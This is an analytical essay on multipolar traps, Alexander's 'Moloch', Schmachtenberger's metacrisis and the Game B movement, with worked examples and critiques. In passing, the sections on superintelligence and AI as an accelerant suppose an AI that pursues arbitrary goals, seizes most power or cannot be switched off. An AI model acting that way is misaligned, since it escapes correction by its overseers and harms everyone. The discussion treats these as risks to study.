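# Metacrisis and Moloch: Daniel Schmachtenberger and Liv Boeree on competition in AI

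## Multipolar traps and Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

Daniel Schmachtenberger is an American writer and speaker on catastrophic risk, and Liv Boeree is a British former poker champion who now hosts a podcast about competition and cooperation. Both build on *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander that Boeree was still recommending on Twitter in 2022. Jim Rutt, a former chief executive of the internet company Network Solutions, and Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur, tried to address the problem the essay describes with Game B, their project for a cooperative social order.

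The problem is competition that leaves everyone worse off even though each competitor acts sensibly. Its smallest version is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In the usual story, police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves ten. If both testify, each serves five. Testifying always shortens a suspect's own sentence (zero years instead of one, or five instead of ten), so both testify and serve five years instead of the one they would have served if both had kept quiet.

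In a multipolar trap, many competitors each do what is best for themselves, and all of them end up worse off. The trap is harder to escape when there are more competitors. Two players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for defecting, and often end up cooperating. In a group of a thousand, a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also hurts the other 998.

Alexander personifies these traps as Moloch, the god to whom children were said to be sacrificed, and takes the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". He uses the name because he thinks picturing a system as a person makes it obvious that no person is in charge of it.

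### The fish farms

Alexander works through the example of a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms, each with a different owner. In clean water, each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including the one that produced it, $1 a month. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. So if *d* farms have no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *d* dollars a month and a farm with one earns 700 − *d*.

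| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

The figures in the essay are correct apart from one small slip. Alexander says a farmer gains $300 by switching off his filter, but the gain is $299, because the farmer's own waste costs him a dollar. The gain is the same however many neighbours have already switched theirs off, which is why filters keep going off until every farm earns nothing. Once 300 farms have joined the first defector, whom Alexander calls Steve, he earns $699, less than the original $700. He would still lose another $299 if he alone switched his filter back on.

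Each filter costs $300 and is worth $1,000 to everyone on the lake combined, but its owner gets only $1 of that. The other $999 is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it.

Steve then proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and the signers start to drop out. A pact can benefit its members without including everyone. With *n* members, each earns *n* − 300 dollars, so members of any pact of more than 300 farms earn more than they would in a fully polluted lake. But each outsider earns *n* dollars, so everyone would rather be an outsider.

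### The general claim

Alexander draws a rule from cases like this. Competitors are striving for some advantage, and one finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse die out or go broke. Soon everyone has made it, so nobody is ahead any longer, and the thing they gave up is gone. The process repeats with other trades until competitors have nothing left to give up.

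*Notes From Moloch*, by the finance blogger behind Moontower Meta, gives an everyday example. A local school system moved the first day of term from late August to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for the year-end standardized tests. If other schools do the same, the rankings return to what they were and everyone has a shorter summer break.

Alexander's own fourteen examples range much more widely. Rats on an island breed up to the limit of their food supply, and the ones that spend time on art leave fewer descendants. A garment maker who would like to pay better wages can't, because a cheaper rival would take the customers. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time at home. Farmers displaced foragers even though farming may have made life worse. He also lists arms races, cancer and local governments'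 tax giveaways to business. He says competition in education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress isn't fierce enough to reduce anyone to subsistence, but that it still wastes a great deal and nobody can stop it.

Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, answered "Meditations on Moloch" at length around the end of 2015 and argued that Alexander had mixed different problems together. Cancer cells don't choose anything. Companies that receive subsidies want them, so corporate welfare isn't an outcome everybody hates. People overpay in a dollar auction (a game in which the losing bidder must pay too) because they don't foresee how the bidding will escalate, and one person explaining the rules can end it. These objections are right about the individual cases and shorten Alexander's list, but they don't apply to the fish farms, the arms races or the garment makers.

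Readers on the forum LessWrong meanwhile related the idea to existing concepts in economics. Under a post by Armstrong (2014), *Moloch*, one commenter pointed to the economist Robert Frank's "positional arms race", in which rivals spend heavily for rank and their spending cancels out. Another said the missing word was "externalities". Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that Alexander's idea was broader, since one of his examples depends on buyers not knowing what is in their coffee. The parts were mostly familiar, but Alexander added the claim that they make up a single process with a direction.

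### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

If the process is so general, it needs explaining that anything good is left. Alexander gives four reasons, and trusts only coordination to last.

Spare resources are one limit on this competition, because they let people spend effort on music or philosophy without a leaner rival wiping them out. Alexander calls the present the "dream time", a name he borrows from the economist Robin Hanson. He expects population growth to use up the surplus eventually. His extreme case is emulated people, software copies of human minds, who could copy themselves until they filled all the available hardware.

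Physical limits also restrain exploitation. A slaveholder who works people to exhaustion gets less work out of them, so even one who cares only about profit has a reason to stop short of that. Technology lets him push people further, and Alexander imagines the same slaveholder with stimulants, cheap complete meals and GPS trackers.

Companies also need to please customers, and politicians need to please voters, so much of what competition maximises is something somebody wants. Alexander thinks this connection is fragile. If coffee growers discovered a pesticide that raised yields but sickened drinkers, competition would push every grower to use it until the drinkers or a regulator found out. Robots that pick coffee would remove the need to attract workers, and better propaganda would let politicians win votes without serving voters.

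Coordination covers anything that changes people's incentives, from governments and guilds to friendships and a classroom rule against cheating. The people who run these institutions compete for jobs and status, so they can fall into traps too. Giving one authority enough power to end every trap risks tyranny, and Alexander calls the choice between traps and tyranny "a really hard problem". New technology may make coordination easier, but he notes that people are also building ways to trade that no government can trace or stop.

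Alexander concludes that the limit of multipolar traps, as technology goes to infinity, is "very bad". His argument would fail if technology strengthened coordination faster than it eroded the other restraints. He gives reasons to doubt that it would, but he doesn't measure either rate.

### Superintelligence and the Gardener

In the essay, these traps culminate in AI, and Alexander describes two bad endings. In the one he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, people build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are, but fail to give it human aims. It then uses everything for some arbitrary goal, usually illustrated as making paper clips. Coordinating against such a machine would be useless because it would hold more than half of all power. The other ending is Hanson's world of emulated minds, which edit themselves to compete better and could edit out love, art and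 finally consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a rich, busy civilisation in which nobody is conscious.

Alexander's good outcome also depends on superintelligence. One that held human values could act as what he calls a Gardener, a single power over the whole universe with no rivals and so no pressure to sacrifice anything to compete. He rejects anything smaller, because even a well-run country that bans dangerous research and controls its markets has neighbours that don't, and their armies, diseases or machines will reach it.

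A critic writing as Hurlock had accused Alexander of hubris for wanting this. Alexander admitted the ambition but denied the hubris. He answered that it is arrogant to expect forces indifferent to human beings to spare them, bargain with them or leave their walled garden alone, and that trying to replace those forces is at least a plan.

Hanson's objection is harder to dismiss. He wrote *Earth a Status Report*, on Overcoming Bias, after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked him to comment on Alexander's essay. He argues there that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for systems that decay from within. A machine Gardener would have no competitor, so nothing outside it could correct its values if they were slightly wrong or drifted later, and Alexander's plan therefore requires getting them right the first time.

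In his 2014 essay, Alexander was interested in what a superintelligence would do to competition. He hardly discusses the rivalry between the companies trying to build one, which Boeree later took up, or any design for large-scale coordination among people.

### Two replies

Nintil's main complaint is that Alexander assumes perfectly selfish people, and that the result would change if they were only 95% selfish. We can test this with the lake example. A farmer who values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own counts the $999 that his filter brings to others as about $50, but running it costs him $299. He would filter out of kindness only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents or more, and most people don't care that much about 999 business rivals.

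Nintil's solution for the lake is a contract that works even if every farmer is perfectly selfish. Every farmer agrees to pay for a filter, the agreement takes effect only if all 1,000 sign, and a court fines anyone who later cheats. Each farmer then earns $700 if he signs and nothing if he doesn't. Mike can't stay out and benefit from the others' filters, because there is no agreement without him.

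The drawback is that every farmer gets a veto. Nintil acknowledges this and considers a holdout who demands a payment *P* from each of the others, which would leave him with 700 + 999*P* dollars and them with 700 − *P*. Since they earn nothing unless he signs, he could in principle ask for nearly all of the lake's $700,000. Nintil's remedy is for the court to decide whether he had a right to pollute in the first place. The contract therefore depends on a court with authority over every farm. That is coordination, the restraint Alexander already trusted most, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the enforcer has to be a government.

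A little loyalty has more effect in another of Alexander's examples, an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or objects. In Nintil's version, a dissenter confides in his family over dinner. Instead of killing him, they talk to friends, and the system unravels. That can happen, but it takes many conversations without a betrayal. If each conversation is 99% safe, the chance of getting through a hundred is about 37%.

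The stronger part of Nintil's case is empirical. Many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks while competing with X.com, but the two companies merged on equal terms in 2000. Nintil also cites studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification, and one that did find some in employment protection. On arms races, it points to shrinking nuclear stockpiles and to Canada and Mexico, which live safely beside the United States even though they could never fight it off. This evidence counts against the view that competitors always get caught in multipolar traps. It is less reassuring about nuclear war, because the world has survived only one Cold War.

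In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the premise that competition is fierce. He goes through the fourteen examples and finds that the world mostly doesn't look like them, though he partly concedes the one about Congress. Military budgets take up moderate shares of the economy, local governments pass rules that businesses dislike, and scientists are repairing their own statistics. Alexander's logic needs nearly perfect competition, in which many sellers offer identical goods, anyone may enter, everyone knows everything and price falls to cost. Mowshowitz's follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, argues that perfect competition would destroy all value, so competition must be imperfect because value remains.

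The deduction is sound, but Alexander could accept it. His four restraints are reasons why competition is imperfect, and he claims they are weakening. Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete, which would matter a lot if a missing restraint proved durable, but he leaves the question of what else protects human values to his later posts. He is more persuasive when he criticizes the essay's effect on readers. People who have absorbed it tend to assume that competitors must make any sacrifice that gives them an advantage, which is usually false in ordinary business and politics.

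Armstrong suggests one restraint on competition that might last. If a party needs some minimum of substance as well as appearance to win an election, then more competitive pressure pushes parties towards the mix that wins and never eliminates substance. One of his readers objected that such a restraint seems much more likely to hold for political parties than for whole societies, since a society that keeps to it may be overrun by one that doesn't.

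Neither Nintil nor Mowshowitz extends this optimism to AI. Nintil sets aside emulated minds and a badly made superintelligence as problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and considers people "mostly safe" until those arrive. Mowshowitz says humanity has long held Moloch off for one more day at a time, but that this "won't cut it against an AGI", a machine with general intelligence.

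## Schmachtenberger's metacrisis and its generator functions

Alexander described how competition wears away things that people value. Daniel Schmachtenberger goes further, claiming that competition of this kind lies behind most of the ways civilisation might destroy itself. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, ecological collapse and runaway AI have separate experts and treaties, but he thinks they come from a few shared causes, which he calls generator functions. He calls the whole set of risks, seen as products of those causes, the metacrisis.

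He is best known for making this case in long interviews, and his wording varies between them. Most of the argument appears in two early ones, a conversation with the podcast Future Thinkers and a 2019 appearance recorded in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*.

### The argument in five steps

1. The catastrophic risks that people create share a small number of causes.
2. One cause is the rivalrous game, a contest in which one side can gain at the expense of others or of shared resources. Such games harm the losers, and they also harm the air, water and public information that everyone depends on.
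3. Technology multiplies the harm. Nobody keeps an advantage for long, because rivals copy a new weapon or a new way of extracting resources and then improve on it. Everyone ends up more powerful and still competing.
4. A finite planet can absorb only so much harm. If the harm grows exponentially it will pass that limit, and the civilisation will "self-terminate".
5. Fixing one risk therefore buys little time, because the same causes soon produce another.

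In his example of a rivalrous game, two tribes would both like to keep a forest standing, but each expects the other to cut it down and use the timber to get ahead in trade or war. Each therefore cuts as fast as it can.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. People have fought wars and stripped land for thousands of years, so rivalry can't explain by itself why this century should be more dangerous than the tenth. Schmachtenberger answers that earlier collapses were local, while today's weapons and supply chains reach everywhere. But harm doesn't have to grow as fast as power does. Vaccines and cleaner engines, for example, add to human power while reducing harm. He also told Future Thinkers that the supply of atoms is fixed and sunlight is limited, while people can copy information almost without limit. This suggests that an economy could keep growing without using ever more material.

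He expects competition to turn such savings back into consumption, and cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. Nate Hagens, a former Wall Street financier, interviewed Schmachtenberger in 2023 on his podcast, The Great Simplification, and said that energy efficiency had risen by 36% since 1990 and energy use by 63%. Those numbers don't establish the paradox. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output grew to about 2.2 times its 1990 level, which would have taken 122% more energy at 1990 efficiency instead of 63% more. Efficiency may well have saved energy while population and incomes pushed consumption up. To show a Jevons effect, Hagens would need evidence that the efficiency gains caused most of the growth.

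### Lions and gazelles

Schmachtenberger uses an argument from evolution to explain why he thinks technology is so destabilising, and he credits the philosopher Forrest Landry with much of it. Mutations occur at similar rates in lions and gazelles. When lions get a little faster, they eat the slowest gazelles, the faster ones breed, and the next generation of gazelles is faster too. Power also varies little within a species. The strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as a typical one.

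Human beings escaped this balance because they can understand why a tool works. Someone who understands that a stone cuts because it is sharp can make a sharper one the same afternoon, and the prey has no time to adapt. Most predators also stay in the habitat they evolved for, but people who had hunted out one place could make new clothes and tools and move to another. Schmachtenberger says that if great white sharks had invented mile-long drift nets, they would have emptied the sea and then starved. Technology has also widened the gaps in power between people. A president with a nuclear arsenal can kill millions of times as many people as an ordinary citizen.

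Nature is less balanced than this account implies. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and a predator that reaches a new island can wipe out the birds there. The stable ecosystems we see are the ones that happened to last. Schmachtenberger partly accepts this when he says that evolution selects whole self-stabilising ecosystems.

His point about speed still holds after that correction, but it applies much better to ecology than to war. Unlike gazelles, rival states can copy a rifle, and he says in step 3 of his argument that they do. Technology therefore keeps restoring a rough balance among the major powers even as it destroys the balance between people and other species. The danger of war comes from how much damage evenly matched states can do to each other, which the lion analogy doesn't help to explain.

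### How many generator functions are there?

| Interview | Underlying causes he names |
|---|---|
| Future Thinkers | Rivalrous games multiplied by technology; man-made systems that consume the natural ones they depend on |
| The Jim Rutt Show, 2019 | The same two, and the fact that breaking things is easier than building them |
| The Great Simplification, 2023 | The pursuit of narrow goals; intelligence without wisdom; markets that reward attention to opportunity over attention to risk |

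Schmachtenberger calls the man-made systems in the table complicated and contrasts them with complex ones, such as forests. A forest organises itself, grows back after a fire and reuses everything that dies in it, so its material moves in closed loops. Somebody has to design a complicated system such as a house or a laptop, which can't repair itself and whose materials follow an open loop from mine to rubbish dump. Open loops deplete resources at one end and pile up waste at the other. He argues that as industry turns forests into houses, the world becomes more fragile and loses the natural systems that could have absorbed a shock.

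He then described these causes to Future Thinkers in two other ways. One is that groups become less effective per member as they grow, until members do better by quietly serving themselves. The other is a gap between choice and causation: people can use science to work out how to bring things about, but it includes no theory of what is worth bringing about, so whoever can pay decides.

In 2019 Schmachtenberger told Rutt that he could prove three generator functions account for every such risk, but that it would take longer than they had. He did explain that he cares about breaking being easier than building because people tend to solve a narrowly defined problem and create a larger one. The plough relieved local famines but later helped turn land into desert, and the car rid cities of horse dung but brought climate change and wars over oil. He also says that checking a technology for every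 long-run harm takes vastly more computation than inventing it. He calls the checking NP-hard, but only as a figure of speech, since the term applies to precisely defined problems in computer science and he doesn't define one.

By 2023 he was telling Hagens that "narrow goal achieving is the underlying generative dynamic", and that economic growth, which Hagens had thought fundamental, was a by-product. When he returned to The Great Simplification in 2024, he gave the examples of leaded petrol, which stopped engines knocking but damaged people's brains, and DDT, which killed mosquitoes very effectively but also killed many other living things.

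These lists call for different remedies, though they overlap and could be read as a single idea at different levels of detail. Recycling all materials wouldn't end an arms race, and ending rivalry wouldn't help anyone foresee what a new chemical will do in fifty years. The individual mechanisms are clear enough, but the charge of vagueness is fair against the claim that they form a complete set, because nobody can check a proof of completeness while the list keeps changing.

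### Rutt's objection

Rutt shares much of Schmachtenberger's worry, but in 2019 he deliberately argued for something less radical. He said ordinary democratic government might cope if it kept money out of politics and made polluters pay for their externalities. He suggested a carbon tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, and a 200% tax on advertising. He also cited the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how real communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation without ruining them. Those communities managed this while surrounded by competitive economies.

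Schmachtenberger replied that this was impossible in principle, whatever the form of government. He said that markets without law fall into traps like the fish farmers'. People create states to prevent this, and a state needs a monopoly of force to enforce its laws. But the people who run it have careers to advance and campaigns to pay for. A company that stands to lose from a law can fund the lawmaker's opponent, hide the money behind a think tank or threaten to move abroad. It will also fight harder than the public, because it has more at stake. He concluded that money is generally more powerful than law.

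A country's laws also don't apply beyond its borders. Rutt proposed a tariff on goods from countries that don't tax carbon. Schmachtenberger answered that other countries would keep buying those goods, the taxing country would fall behind, and its voters would demand repeal. Nobody can force a state with nuclear weapons to comply either. He thinks small groups will eventually have weapons of comparable power, such as an engineered pathogen set for release if its owner is arrested, and that police won't be able to coerce them. Total surveillance might make coercion possible, but he expects a society that controlled its people so tightly to stop innovating and fail.

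All this shows that regulation is difficult and often fails. To show that it is impossible, Schmachtenberger would have to state his assumptions and demonstrate that no set of laws could hold under them, which he doesn't do. His later interviews contain counterexamples. On The Great Simplification in 2023, he said that a state can keep loggers out of its national forests however much they stand to gain, because it has more force than they do. He also praised the Jewish Sabbath as a law that prevents a multipolar trap, because if anyone may work seven days a week, soon everyone has to. In 2024 he gave the further example of the peoples of the Pacific Northwest, who he says had rules that better fishing hooks should be used to spend less time fishing, not to catch more fish.

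Agreements between countries are harder to reach, but they exist. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Some of the substitutes were strong greenhouse gases, which is the pattern Schmachtenberger warns about, but in 2016 governments amended the treaty to phase those down too. Carbon is a much harder case because far more of the economy depends on it, but the ozone treaty shows that a trade penalty of the kind Rutt suggested can work among rival states.

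Schmachtenberger never answers the point about Ostrom directly. The closest he comes is a discussion of tribes of up to about 150 people, where everyone can see what everyone else is doing and no one gains by cheating. He and Ostrom seem to agree about small groups, but how far such arrangements can grow remains an open question.

His argument about weapons in the hands of small groups is the strongest part of the reply, because enforcement would have to succeed nearly every time. But any society that replaced the present one would face the same problem. Rutt made a similar point when he noted that anthropologists find some sociopaths almost everywhere.

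### AI as an accelerant

In 2023 Schmachtenberger said AI worsens other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, calling it "an accelerant to all of them", whereas most discussions list it beside them. He makes an exception for an autonomous AI that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off. He counts that as one more risk within the metacrisis, and thinks it could be the end of everything.

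Schmachtenberger argues that AI accelerates the others because it combines with every other technology. Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help people build drones and design microbes. It can also help with propaganda, finance and the design of chips for better AI. A system built to find cancer drugs can help someone else find poisons, and one that makes supply chains efficient can show where to break them. AI can also do damage when everyone uses it legally. For example, if it makes mining cheaper, companies dig deposits that weren't profitable before.

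Schmachtenberger describes companies, states and markets as "already a general autonomous super intelligence" that runs on human beings instead of computer chips. The market pays some people to find new ways of turning the world into money and pays others to exploit what they find. Nobody chooses the overall result. Like the paper-clip machine in Alexander's essay, the system pursues a target and ignores whatever the target leaves out. Gross domestic product, for instance, can rise with war and addiction. He says that adding more measures to the target doesn't solve the problem, because something that matters will always be missing.

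Taken literally, the comparison goes too far. A market has no single aim, and consumers, unions, courts and voters change its behaviour all the time without having to outwit it. But the comparison does illustrate why making AI obedient isn't enough. A system that does exactly what its owner wants will still cause harm if what the owner wants is narrow.

Schmachtenberger concludes from this that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI within capitalism or among competing states. The builders would need to aim for "the thriving of all life in perpetuity". But he has also said that no list of measures can capture what matters, which leaves outsiders with no obvious way to tell whether a group has this aim.

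### Other metacrises, and the polycrisis

Other writers use the word metacrisis differently. *Metacrisis*, an overview in the newsletter The Wider Angle, groups these writers by whether they trace the root problem to people's minds and culture or to economic and political structures. Schmachtenberger is the best-known representative of the structural view.

The word "metacrisis" took on its present meaning partly through a 2015 anthology in which Nicholas Hedlund and three co-authors argued that political, economic and ecological crises can't be understood apart from how people interpret them. Zak Stein, an education philosopher who co-founded the Civilization Research Institute with Schmachtenberger, sees the metacrisis as a failure to pass on a culture from one generation to the next, which shows up as crises of meaning, sense-making, capability and legitimacy. Jonathan Rowson, a chess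 grandmaster turned writer, also emphasises emotional, educational and spiritual causes, but he doubts that anyone can reliably map the whole metacrisis. Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell argued in 2025 that coordination problems are less fundamental than the modern beliefs that people are separate from nature, that they are rational individuals and that material progress will continue.

Schmachtenberger agrees that wisdom and culture matter, but says that a company with a wiser culture would lose to a faster, less careful one. That is a good reply if competition is as fierce as he thinks, which Mowshowitz disputes. These writers also disagree about the root cause, so evidence for one account of the metacrisis isn't necessarily evidence for another.

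Research on the polycrisis makes a more modest claim. A polycrisis consists of several crises that interact and worsen one another, whether or not they share a root. *Metacrisis* cites recent attempts to analyse these interactions with the tools of complexity science, including Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) on the causal mechanisms that entangle crises and Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) on systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk. A claim about mechanisms is easier to test because researchers can check each link separately, for example whether a drought raised the price of grain, and then whether the higher price brought down a government. Schmachtenberger must also show that the drought and the government's weakness have a common origin.

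### What would count against it?

Schmachtenberger claims that the catastrophic risks people create share causes, so an asteroid wouldn't be a counterexample. A better one would be a disaster that could happen even in a fully cooperative world. Suppose the only AI laboratory on Earth, under no deadline, misjudged the goals of the system it built. With no rivalry to blame, Schmachtenberger could point to narrow goals or the difficulty of foreseeing harm, but each cause he adds makes his claim less informative. A fair test would be to fix the list of causes in advance and ask people who don't share his views to sort past disasters and near misses by cause. If they couldn't agree on most cases, or if many cases fit none of the causes, that would count heavily against his claim.

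Even if all the risks share a cause, that cause may not be the best thing to work on. Every house fire needs oxygen, but cities reduce the harm from fires with better wiring and smoke alarms.

The claim that fixing one risk gains little time depends on the risks being similar in size. If ten independent risks each had a 0.1% chance per year of ending civilisation, the total would be about 1% a year, for an expected wait of about 100 years. Removing one would extend the wait to about 111 years. But if one risk accounted for 0.91% and the other nine for 0.01% each, removing the largest would extend the wait from about 100 years to about 1,100.

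Schmachtenberger would say that the danger is growing, which changes the answer. If the total danger doubles every ten years, cutting it by a tenth sets it back by only a year and a half. He told Future Thinkers something close to this, that solving one problem delays the collapse by a year at most. Cutting the total by 91% would set it back by 35 years. So he is right if the danger is spread evenly over many risks and rising fast, and wrong if one or two risks dominate or if the total is roughly flat. He doesn't estimate the distribution or the growth rate. Someone who accepted his whole diagnosis might still start with the largest risk, because changing the underlying causes would take decades.

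## Game B and the third attractor

Game B is an attempt to change those underlying causes anyway, and its supporters expect it to take decades. At different times the name has meant a way of recruiting for a political party, a theory of civilisation and a large Facebook group.

### From a political party to "spore mode"

Rutt and Hall met through the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre where Hall had recently become a trustee. In *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a Denizen podcast interview, Rutt recalls a three- or four-hour conversation in about 2008 in which they found they saw society's problems in much the same way. In 2012 he put his ideas into a 64-page paper and sent it to Hall first. That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to start a political party, though none of them knew how.

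They launched the Emancipation Party before the end of the year, with 25 or 30 core members. It called for a basic income, a new monetary system and an end to the war on drugs. At first Game B was only a way into the party, and Hall drew it on the office whiteboard as a ramp. The group kept meeting every six weeks or so, and most members came to think that reforms wouldn't be enough unless culture changed too. The party faded, and Game B became the group's project.

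Then the group fell apart. Members who wanted to redesign institutions could no longer get along with those who thought people had to work on themselves first. Rutt says the group had never discussed how to govern itself. Around 2013 he declared "spore mode", meaning that members would scatter with what they had learned and that Game B might start again in better conditions.

Hall continued to develop the theory with Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry. The name resurfaced on social media in about 2018, and people who searched for it found a nearly dormant Facebook group that Rutt had set up for the old members. The group soon gained several thousand new members.

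Rutt, who had brain cancer, died on 27 May 2026. He worked on a book about Game B "right up to the end", according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. A reader commenting on an obituary by Rowson (2026) said they had seen part of a series of Game B essays earlier in the year and hoped that Rutt's family would release them. Neither the book nor the essays seem to have come out.

### What the two names mean

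Hall explains Game A through a history of humanity in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*, warning that most of it is rough and some of it is probably wrong. People once lived in bands of up to about 150, the Dunbar number, which is roughly how many people one person can keep track of. When a band grew too big, it split and half moved on. Once the good land was full, a group had to make a living from nature, compete with other groups, and stop its members from cheating one another as their numbers passed 150. Game A is Hall's name for the tools that solved all three problems, including farming, writing and hierarchy. Neighbouring bands could flee, submit or adopt the same tools. Rutt adds that nobody could return to foraging peacefully, because farmland feeds far more people.

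As evidence of conquest, Hall cites genetic research suggesting that about 90% of male lines died out around the time farming spread. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because clans that trace descent through fathers can produce the same pattern without killing if some grow and others dwindle. But few people would dispute the broader point that farming societies displaced foragers.

Rutt defines Game B as "a new civilization-level social operating system". Hall defines it as a system that can organise very large numbers of people without destroying itself, as he thinks every Game A society eventually does, and without being as easy to conquer as the foragers were.

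People use "Game B" for a goal, a set of design principles and a community. The goal is a lasting civilisation in which nobody needs to win at anyone else's expense. The principles appear in *A Journey to GameB*, a free online course adapted from an earlier article. Game B should be self-organised, networked, decentralised and "metastable", meaning it keeps adapting but stays recognisably itself for perhaps a few hundred years. The community is loose. The writer Lydia Laurenson encountered it in 2013, and Laurenson (2026), in *RIP Jim Rutt (1953-2026), and Thoughts On Philanthropy And Culture-Building*, recalls conversations so abstract that they "drove me up the wall". She also recalls that Rutt, who barely knew her, sent her money in 2024 when she was raising a small child alone.

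It matters which of these someone is defending. The members' generosity isn't evidence that the principles would work for millions of strangers, and the break-up in 2013 doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

Hall and Rutt also wanted different things from the project. Rutt leaned towards practice and institutions, and wanted people to found communities and see what happened. Hall leans towards theory, because experiments are expensive and good theory makes their failures more informative. He would start with what people can do now, such as becoming better parents or behaving decently on Twitter. He is also wary of definitions, because people who have learned the words may think they already understand the ideas. That's a reasonable worry, but even an incomplete definition can specify what would count as failure.

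### Between catastrophe and control

Schmachtenberger calls the future he hopes for the third attractor. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into. Green Pill's *The Metacrisis with Daniel Schmachtenberger* names the other two as catastrophe and dystopia, and by dystopia he means lasting, oppressive control. The third would be a stable civilisation that keeps its powerful technology and avoids both. Rowson notes that Rutt called Game B the "fifth attractor" because he counted four bad ones: neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse.

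A defence against one bad outcome can bring the other closer. Suppose a million people had the skill to engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and one of them tried to release it each year. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would miss about one every hundred years. If cheaper equipment raised the number of capable people to a hundred million, and the same share of them tried, the police would miss one a year. To miss only one a century, they would have to stop 99.99% of attempts, which might mean watching every laboratory, parcel and private message. A government that can do that can also find every journalist's source and every opposition meeting, and it would keep that power after the danger had passed. If citizens then dismantled the system, or moved their work to places the state couldn't see, they would make an attack easier again.

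Some defences avoid this trade-off. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without reading anyone's messages. Better ventilation, masks and faster vaccines limit an outbreak whoever started it. These defences may not be enough against the worst pathogens, but each reduces the surveillance needed for a given level of safety. This is probably the most practical meaning of the third attractor, and work on it can start without replacing civilisation.

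### Shopping carts

Schmachtenberger wants to remove the rivalry that pushes people towards either outcome. He told Future Thinkers that a supermarket with 10,000 customers a month needs only about 200 carts to cover its busiest hour, plus perhaps 20 spares. Nobody resents another shopper for taking one. If customers had to own their carts, they would need fifty times as many. He would share cars in the same way, since they are parked about 95% of the time.

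Shared carts are non-rivalrous because your use of one takes nothing from me, though it doesn't help me either. An anti-rivalrous good, such as a language, becomes more valuable to each person as more people use it. Schmachtenberger argues that shared transport can be anti-rivalrous indirectly, because people who can travel freely to schools, workshops and music studios will make things that enrich everyone. This holds only if they share what they make. He criticizes software companies for using patents to keep a product scarce when another copy costs them nothing, though he accepts that they must first earn back the cost of writing it.

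Even the carts become rivalrous when demand exceeds supply. Before a hurricane, a thousand people may want those 220 carts at once. Peak demand also limits the savings from sharing cars. If a fifth of all cars are on the road at rush hour, one shared car can replace only five, not the 20 suggested by an average use of 5% of the time.

Land is harder to share because people need much of it at the same time. They can take turns on a tennis court, but almost everyone wants a bed at night, and good design can't give a city a second riverfront. Making status abundant would defeat its purpose, because coming first is worth nothing if everyone does it. A society can create more contests, so that a mediocre lawyer can be the best bass in the choir, but this only eases the rivalry. More military power makes things worse, since each country's missiles make its neighbours less safe. Schmachtenberger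 himself expects that states that signed a ban on AI weapons would keep building them in secret.

Anti-rivalrous goods could therefore become a much larger part of the economy and still leave out most of what people and states fight over.

### Surviving beside Game A

A cooperative order has to survive among competitors who are willing to exploit it. Alexander described this selection problem, in which those who give up something valuable for an advantage displace those who refuse. Schmachtenberger says that cultures devoted to art, education and health care gave their people better lives than warlike cultures did, but "they all got murdered." Everyone else, he says, then had to build an army or die.

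The community's wiki, which Rowson quotes, says it could go differently this time because a Game B system can outcompete exploitative ones "through manifest appeal and willful, voluntary participation". The idea is that people who trust each other should solve problems better than people who hide information from their colleagues, and outsiders who see the results should want to join.

This has happened with information. Rutt's example is TCP/IP, the shared rules the internet uses to send data. It beat several rival standards and became more useful with each network that adopted it. Wikipedia outgrew commercial encyclopedias in a similar way. But TCP/IP had a powerful backer in the US Defense Department, which paid for its development and required its own network to switch to it in 1983.

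Appeal can work between states too. The European Union grew from six founding members to 27 largely because its neighbours wanted to join. But most members also belong to NATO, a nuclear-armed alliance, so the Union's growth doesn't show that appeal can protect a society from attack.

Israel's kibbutzim are a closer test of communal life. These villages, typically of a few hundred people, traditionally shared their income equally while trading with an ordinary economy. More than 250 still exist, over a century after the first. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, though, most gave up equal pay, partly because their most skilled members could earn more by leaving. Any community that relies on voluntary participation has this problem, because generous terms appeal most to the people who would contribute least. Israel's army also defended the kibbutzim, and many kibbutz members served in it.

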